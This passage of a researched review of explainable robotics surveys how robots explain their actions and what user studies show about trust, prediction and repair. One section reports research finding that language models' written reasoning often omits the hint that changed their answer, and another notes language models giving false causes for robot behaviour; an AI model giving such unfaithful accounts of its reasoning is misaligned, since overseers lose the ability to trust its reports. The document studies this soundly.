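Because the derived answer still exists, software could provide a better check by extracting every comparison and number from the new text and looking them up in the original. The published example would pass, since it correctly reports that one run took 28.20 time units, with 12 tasks and no doubts, and the other took 40.35, with 18 tasks and three doubts. At least one rewrite, which turned a very long comparison into 941 words of bullet points, was harder to read than the original. The researchers recommend that users inspect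 the output, which has not yet been tested with listeners.

Having a language model compose the answer is riskier, because there is no derived answer to check it against. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a system that gives a language model a description of what a robot can do and what it has done in the past five minutes, and instructs it to answer "as if you were the robot". In one version, a second model then adapts the answer to what the user already knows. The researchers evaluated the approach for a hospital patrol robot and a kitchen assistant. If the log records that the robot stopped and that a person was standing nearby, the model may say that the robot stopped because of the person, even if the real cause was a low battery.

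The single language model in the HEXAR test, phi4, composed its answers this way, and more than a quarter of them included something false. A stronger model would probably do better with the same logs, but no model can reliably recover a cause that is missing from the logs.

Making the model draw on a knowledge graph can limit how much it makes up. A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links, such as a link from "cup" to "kitchen" labelled "is in". *KG-Retailbot* (Xu, Yuan and Dogramadzi, 2026) uses one for a chatbot that explains a robot's work in a retail setting. *Why the Robot Said No* (Sobczak and Kelesoglu, 2026) applies the idea to robots that plan with language models. A knowledge graph can stop a robot from mentioning a cupboard that does not exist, but the robot could still explain its decision with a true fact that played no part in it.

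Refusals are easier to explain faithfully if a separate component makes them. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) puts such a component in front of the planner. It estimates the risk that an instruction is ambiguous, involves a hallucination or conflicts with the robot's knowledge, and then decides whether to carry out the instruction, ask for clarification or reject it. If the conflict estimate triggered the rejection, the robot can truthfully give the conflict as its reason. The person would then know what to dispute, even though the estimate might be mistaken.

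### When a model explains its own actions

Some models choose an action and also write a reason for it. The same network produces both the text and the action, but one need not depend on the other, so the written reason may not explain why the model chose the action, even though people may assume it does.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models give faithful accounts of their reasoning. They added hints about the answers to test questions and, when a hint changed a model's answer, checked whether its account mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. These percentages don't apply to current robots, because both models date from early 2025 and the questions had nothing to do with robots. The experimental design can still be used for robots, because the researchers knew what had changed the answer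 and could check whether the model reported it.

For models that control vehicles or robot arms, the evidence is more indirect, as in the driving study by Foutter and colleagues. William Chen and colleagues (2025) trained robot policies to write out their reasoning before acting. These policies outperformed ones without such training even when they skipped the writing during deployment to save time. Much of the benefit therefore came from what the network learned during training, and a robot that acts equally well without its written reasons cannot depend heavily on them. However, letting the network read its own reasoning did help it use what it had learned.

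An experimenter can test whether the robot's written reasoning affects its action by editing the text and leaving the image alone. Suppose a robot writes that the cup is on the left and reaches left. If the experimenter changes "left" to "right" before the robot moves and it still reaches left, the sentence was not guiding the arm. If the arm goes right, the sentence influences the action. Even then, the model may have left out something else that affected the action, as the language models did with the hints.

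### Build for explanation, or explain afterwards?

Because of these difficulties, some researchers argue that designers should avoid opaque models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case in 2019, for high-stakes decisions in general. She argued that an explanation that matched a black-box model in every case could replace the model, while any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and people cannot tell which. Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially when the data have well-defined, meaningful features.

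The argument about replacement is strong against decision trees that imitate a whole policy but weaker against explanations of single decisions. A sufficient reason, for example, can be exactly true of one output without reproducing the rest of the network.

In a related argument about robots, Sridharan says that designers choose models that are hard to understand and revise, then spend considerable resources trying to make the models' decisions consistent and understandable. Robots also have to adapt quickly with limited data and computing power. For teamwork with unfamiliar partners, Sridharan reports better results than leading learned methods while using about 5,000 training examples instead of several hundred thousand. Sridharan concedes that large learned models can perform impressively when the possible situations are reasonably well defined in advance and resources are plentiful.

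The main reply is that nobody can write rules for many robot tasks. People can fold a towel or catch a slipping cup, but they can't say when each finger should move. Even the tabletop robot learned what "above" looks like from labelled images, and it relies on built-in probabilistic software to plan its arm's motion. Its rules explain why it lifted the blue block, but not why its gripper closed at the angle it did.

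Sridharan accepts deep networks as one tool among several, so the disagreement is about what should choose between named actions, such as fetching milk, opening a fridge or waiting for a teammate. The case for rules is good here, because the robot can explain its choice faithfully using the same knowledge that it plans with. Folding a towel may not divide into steps like these. If one network turns images into continuous movement, a fact such as "the corner is under the fold" may never exist as a separate reason.

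To test whether rules also lead to better plans, Dodampegama and Sridharan let GPT-4o mini choose the household agent's actions directly. The prompt included a worked example and listed the available actions, the current state of the house, which places were next to each other, and rules such as carrying no more than two objects. When the model chose an impossible action, the researchers explained the mistake and let it try again, up to three times per trial.

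Across 100 daily routines, the team needed about 1.5 times as many steps and 1.5 times as much time when GPT-4o mini planned the agent's actions as when the agent planned with rules. With a rule-based agent that predicted neither its teammate's actions nor future chores, the team needed only 1.4 times as many steps. In one case, GPT-4o mini tried to go straight to the living room desk, although the prompt marked the rule against moving to non-adjacent places as critical.

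Dodampegama and Sridharan conclude that language models are not designed to compute plans for non-trivial tasks. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that GPT-4o mini planned badly in this household with this prompt. That model was a small one from 2024, and far stronger ones were available when the paper came out in June 2026. Running the same 100 routines with a current model would be a fairer test of language models as planners.

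A model can choose the right action and still give a false account of why, so better plans would not guarantee true explanations. Designers could, however, let a learned model propose actions and have explicit rules check each one before the robot moves. If the rules reject a proposal to put the pitcher on the duck because the duck's surface is irregular, the robot can faithfully give that as the reason. If they accept a proposal to pick up the blue block, the robot can say only that no rule prohibited it. Explaining why the model proposed the blue block rather than the pig would still require one of the methods for explaining a network.

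## What explanations do for the people who work with robots

*A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, by Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, lists the benefits researchers expect when robots explain themselves: a better impression of the robot, more reliability, more trust and often better teamwork. These could be four separate benefits, each with its own measure, for someone who shares a table with a robot.

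| Possible benefit | A direct way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Predicting the robot | People say what it will do in a new situation, then researchers compare this with what it does |
| Repairing its errors | People name the fault and choose a fix, then researchers check whether both are right |
| Trusting it the right amount | Researchers count how often people follow the robot when it is right and when it is wrong |
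| Liking it | People rate their satisfaction or say which explanation they prefer |

Ratings are the easiest of these to collect, and researchers often use them as evidence for the other benefits. In *Trust Through Transparency* (2025), 30 students and staff watched a mobile robot, and two-thirds agreed that its explanations had increased their trust. Participants in *CausalXRL* (2026) rated causal explanations of learned agents highly for predictability and reliability. These ratings do not show whether the participants could predict what the robot or agent would do next.

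Ratings of trust and satisfaction also tend to rise and fall together. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) reports a strong correlation between them under all three kinds of explanation it tested. Good explanations may build trust, but the correlation may also arise because people who like a robot rate it highly on every questionnaire.

People can misjudge their own trust, too. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, had people supervise a robot while doing a second task, so that their behaviour would reveal how much they trusted it. Explanations affected this behaviour at first, but the effect faded over more trials. The participants' survey answers did not reflect these changes. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) therefore recommends combining a trust scale with a measure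 of behaviour, such as how often people rely on the robot.

An explanation can make people trust a robot too much. If a robot judges stacks correctly 60% of the time, an explanation that persuades people to follow the robot's judgment 90% of the time does harm.

### Predicting a robot that opens bottles

The experiment that comes closest to comparing relational explanation with feature attribution used medicine bottles with safety caps. Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, trained a two-armed Baxter robot on 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove that measured force. The robot combined a grammar of action sequences, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, with a neural network that predicted the next action from the forces on its gripper.

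The researchers divided 150 people into five groups. Everyone watched a video of the robot opening a bottle and another of it failing to open the same bottle. Four of the groups also received an explanation:

- **Symbolic:** a tree of the robot's planned steps, updated as it worked.
- **Haptic:** a picture of the gripper, coloured from green for no force to red for strong force.
- **Combined:** both of these displays.
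- **Text:** a summary at the end of why the robot had succeeded or failed.

Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without an explanation and repeatedly chose the robot's next action from eight options. The averages below come from the supplement by Edmonds and colleagues. Each effect, calculated from the supplement's figures, is the difference in standard deviations from the group that received no explanation.

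| Explanation | Trust | Correct predictions | Effect on trust | Effect on prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48% | – | – |
| Symbolic | 81.9 | 64% | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Haptic | 75.7 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Combined | 82.6 | 64% | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Text | 70.1 | 59% | −0.08 | 0.57 |

Symbolic explanations clearly helped people predict the robot, but the evidence on trust is weaker. Five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for that number. Dividing the usual 5% threshold by ten leaves only two significant results, the gains in prediction from the symbolic and combined explanations.

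The symbolic and haptic groups did not differ significantly on either measure. The symbolic group's prediction accuracy was 10 percentage points (0.44 standard deviations) higher, but an experiment with 30 people per group would detect a true difference of that size less than half the time. The result therefore leaves open whether symbolic explanations are better than haptic ones.

Edmonds and colleagues treat correct predictions as a second measure of trust. This is a mistake, because a robot that drops every bottle is easy to predict but shouldn't be trusted with one. In their study, the text group predicted the robot's behavior better than the group without an explanation but trusted it slightly less. The researchers also treated higher trust as better, although they had tested the robot 31 times on each bottle and could have checked whether people's trust matched its success rate.

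The two displays only partly resemble the explanations compared here. The symbolic tree shows the robot's steps but not the facts or rules that made them necessary. The haptic picture shows the measured forces but doesn't show how much each one contributed to the network's choice, which feature attribution would. The symbolic tree also used the names of the actions that people later had to choose from, which may have given the group that saw it an advantage.

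### Finding the fault and the fix

Repair matters most when a robot stops and the only person nearby is not an engineer. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) studied this situation with a simulated Fetch robot that had to carry objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot could fail for six reasons, such as the object being hidden or too far away.

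Participants first diagnosed six failures without help and suggested a fix for each. They then diagnosed twelve more, either without an explanation or with one of four kinds. If the object was hidden, these were:

| | Without the last completed action | With the last completed action |
|---|---|---|
| Failed action only | It could not find the object | It finished scanning but could not find the object |
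| Failed action and cause | It could not find the object because the object is hidden | It finished scanning but could not find the object because the object is hidden |

The researchers excluded ten people who had made no mistakes in the first round and measured how much the F1 scores of the remaining 70 improved. Explanations that gave the cause improved diagnosis by about 1.2 standard deviations more than no explanation, and by about 0.8 more than explanations that gave only the failed action. These figures are estimates from the reported test statistics. Mentioning the last completed action also helped compared with no explanation, and the researchers recommend including both.

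The gain in diagnosis is unsurprising, because "the object is hidden" is almost the diagnosis itself. Choosing a fix is a better test, since people have to work out what to do with the information. People told the cause did about one standard deviation better at this than people given no explanation, but Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over people told only which action failed.

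This is still encouraging for relational explanation, because the cause in these messages is the sort of fact the tabletop robot gets from a blocking rule. However, the researchers wrote the messages and knew the true cause, so the experiment shows the value of a correct relational explanation, not how often a robot would produce one.

In a second experiment with 41 people, a neural network wrote the explanations for failures in an office it had not seen in training. People diagnosed the failures about as well with these explanations as with the handwritten ones, but groups of 12 to 15 are too small to show that the two kinds were equally good. Ten versions of the network averaged 82% accuracy. They sometimes confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to other objects, and someone who believed the wrong explanation would move the object to the wrong place.

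Pictures can also help people diagnose failures. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people to work out why simulated agents had failed to make coffee. The recipes used ingredients such as lava, so common sense was little help. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had moved, removed or blocked an object.

All participants saw a video and four snapshots. One group also saw a generated image beside each snapshot, showing a version of the scene in which the agent would have chosen the right action. Participants then chose one of 16 combinations of an object and what had happened to it.

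| What the researchers changed | Correct without the images | Correct with the images |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 33% | 86% |
| Removed an essential object | 42% | 84% |
| Blocked an essential object | 27% | 62% |
| Removed a non-essential object | 3% | 27% |
| All scenarios | 27% | 65% |

This is a large effect, and the images did not make people slower. The images work like a contrastive explanation without words, because the viewer compares the real scene with the one the agent needed. The researchers deliberately trained the agents in an unchanging world, which made the agents' expectations unusually clear. The images may be less helpful for a robot trained in varied kitchens.

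The group with the images also reported more trust, although all four agents had failed. Some participants may have been rating the error reports rather than the agents, since one question was about being wary of "the tool". If they were rating the agents, the explanations helped them find the faults but also made them trust the faulty agents more.

### Heatmaps and reward bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared heatmaps with another kind of explanation for the same decisions. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and had to attack one of four areas of the map at each of 14 decision points. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost them for damaging friends.

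The agent estimated the value of an action `a` in a situation `s` by adding up separate predictions for six types of reward `c`, such as "enemy fort destroyed":

```
Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)
```

Reward bars show these predictions for each action in terms of outcomes that people understand, but the bars contain no rules. The researchers made the saliency maps by changing a property of an object, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and measuring how much the predictions changed.

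The 124 participants had not studied AI. Each saw the bars, the maps, both or neither. At each decision point, they predicted the agent's choice before seeing its action and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions.

Only the group with both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, seeing reward bars accounted for about 5% of the variation in scores, a significant effect. Seeing saliency maps accounted for about 2%, which was not significant. People also noticed different things depending on which explanation they saw. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen the maps. Eight people noticed that the agent greatly overestimated its future penalties for hitting friends,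 and all of them had seen the bars. The overestimate was a real fault in what the agent had learned, so the bars could have helped an engineer find it.

Better descriptions did not lead to better predictions. No group's predictions improved over the session, and when the agent made a counterintuitive choice, every group did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. At three decision points, people with both explanations predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, against 10 for the other three groups combined.

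*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) also found that saliency maps helped people predict what a Pac-Man agent would do no better than plain screenshots did. As with the Atari agents, a saliency map can show that the tank's health matters to a decision, but not how it affects that decision.

### When an explanation lowers trust

Even explanations in terms of beliefs and goals do not always help. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs and desires. In one example, an agent fetches its staff card on the way to get coffee from the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" lists six beliefs, desires and preferences. If the question is why it took its own card rather than a colleague's, the answer needs only two of them, that its own card was available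 and that it preferred to use it.

Winikoff showed people three situations involving a pancake robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone, with full explanations, contrastive explanations or no explanation. In the analysis of 104 people, contrastive explanations led to significantly more trust than full ones, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. On a five-point scale, median trust in the two machines was 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, 3.33 and 3.5 with no explanation, and between 3.0 and 3.2 with full explanations.

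In two of the six situations, people who read the full explanation were significantly less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. Winikoff treats the machines as trustworthy, so lower confidence was a worse result. Winikoff suggests that the explanations may have been too long or complex. Participants nevertheless preferred the full explanation in two situations and the contrastive one in two others, so their preferences were a poor guide to which explanation increased trust.

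The study also shows that trust ratings can be unreliable. Winikoff measured trust with a single question and a longer questionnaire, and excluded 27 of 131 attentive participants because their answers to the two differed too much.

An explanation may also take time to work. In *When Robots Say No*, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that at one point declined to help them immediately. Trust fell about as much whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time when the robot did. Measuring trust only just after the refusal would have missed this benefit.

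### When people want an explanation and what they expect

Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024), in *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, showed 186 people 16 videos of robots in seven types of situation and asked how the robot should respond. Explanations of why something had happened were among the two highest-rated responses in every type except the one where the robot behaved normally and succeeded. Apologies and requests for help were useful in far fewer situations. According to STAI CDT's *Lennart Wachowiak has paper accepted to HRI2024* (2024), people want an explanation when, for example, a robot breaks a social norm or is unsure how to carry out a request.

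People especially want explanations when a robot fails. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of reach. In all six versions of the scene, participants wanted to hear why it had failed, even when it shook its head, which the researchers had thought might be enough of an explanation. Explaining before the failure may be better still. LeMasurier (2024) found that people rated a robot as more intelligent and trustworthy when it predicted a problem and explained it in advance than when it explained afterwards.

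A robot's appearance slightly changes the explanations people expect from it. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed each of 180 people one of three household robots (a one-armed machine, a small humanoid or a very lifelike android) and asked them to write the explanations they would expect for ten of its actions.

People attributed mental capacities to the robot in 64% of explanations for the machine, 72% for the humanoid and 74% for the android. They were less likely to mention sensors and scanning, or an instruction from the user, when the robot was more human-like. The overall correlation with appearance was weak (0.18), and most explanations treated even the least human-like robot as having a mind.

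That last result depends on a broad definition. Kopecka and Such counted "The fridge was empty" as attributing perception to the robot, although the sentence mentions only a fridge. Many of the expected explanations were facts like this one or goals, such as keeping a plant healthy, and a relational explanation can supply both. These explanations are only a starting point for designers, because Kopecka and Such did not test whether people would prefer them or find them useful.

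### How to compare the two kinds fairly

None of these experiments compares relational explanation with feature attribution on the same robot. The 2019, 2021 and 2023 studies of rule-based relational explanations did not test users, and the 2026 household study used simulated humans. Experiments on model reconciliation involved people but did not include heatmaps.

A fair experiment could explain each of the tabletop robot's decisions about whether to put a ball on a stack in two ways, with a relational explanation and with a heatmap. The robot's networks turn an image into literals, and its rules determine the decision from those literals. The relational explanation would give the literals and the rule. To make the heatmap, software would cover random combinations of image regions, run the whole program again each time, and score each region by how often covering it changed the decision.

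1. **Plant faults in both parts.** Half the faults should be in the rules, such as a missing rule about irregular surfaces, and half in the image network, such as the green-table shortcut. With only one kind of fault, the researchers would largely determine the winner in advance.
2. **Use four groups.** People would see relational explanations, heatmaps, both or neither, with the same time to study each stack.
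3. **Test prediction without explanations.** Participants would say whether the robot will place the ball on new stacks, including some that it misjudges. They should answer by choosing between pictures, so that the relational group does not benefit from having seen the words in the test.
4. **Carry out the repairs.** Participants would choose a change, such as replacing the duck, adding a rule or collecting images with other tables. The researchers would make that change and run the robot again on new stacks.
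5. **Measure reliance.** Participants would earn money for correct judgements and decide each time whether to follow the robot. Following it when it is wrong is over-reliance, and overruling it when it is right is under-reliance.
6. **Ask about satisfaction last.** The researchers could then check whether the explanations people liked were the ones that helped them.

The robot should generate all the explanations itself, including the bad ones. *What Would I Do If...?* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà) points out that most research on robot explanations takes place in controlled settings, often with explanations that researchers selected by hand. The experiment should also include engineers and people without technical training, since a heatmap may be more useful to someone who already knows that networks can learn shortcuts.

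The groups would have to be much larger than those in the bottle experiment. The researchers would need about 83 people per group, or about 330 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. They would also need many different stacks, because both Anderson's and Winikoff's results varied from one situation to the next.

The group with both explanations would also have to decide which one to believe when the relational explanation identifies the stack as the cause and the heatmap highlights the table.
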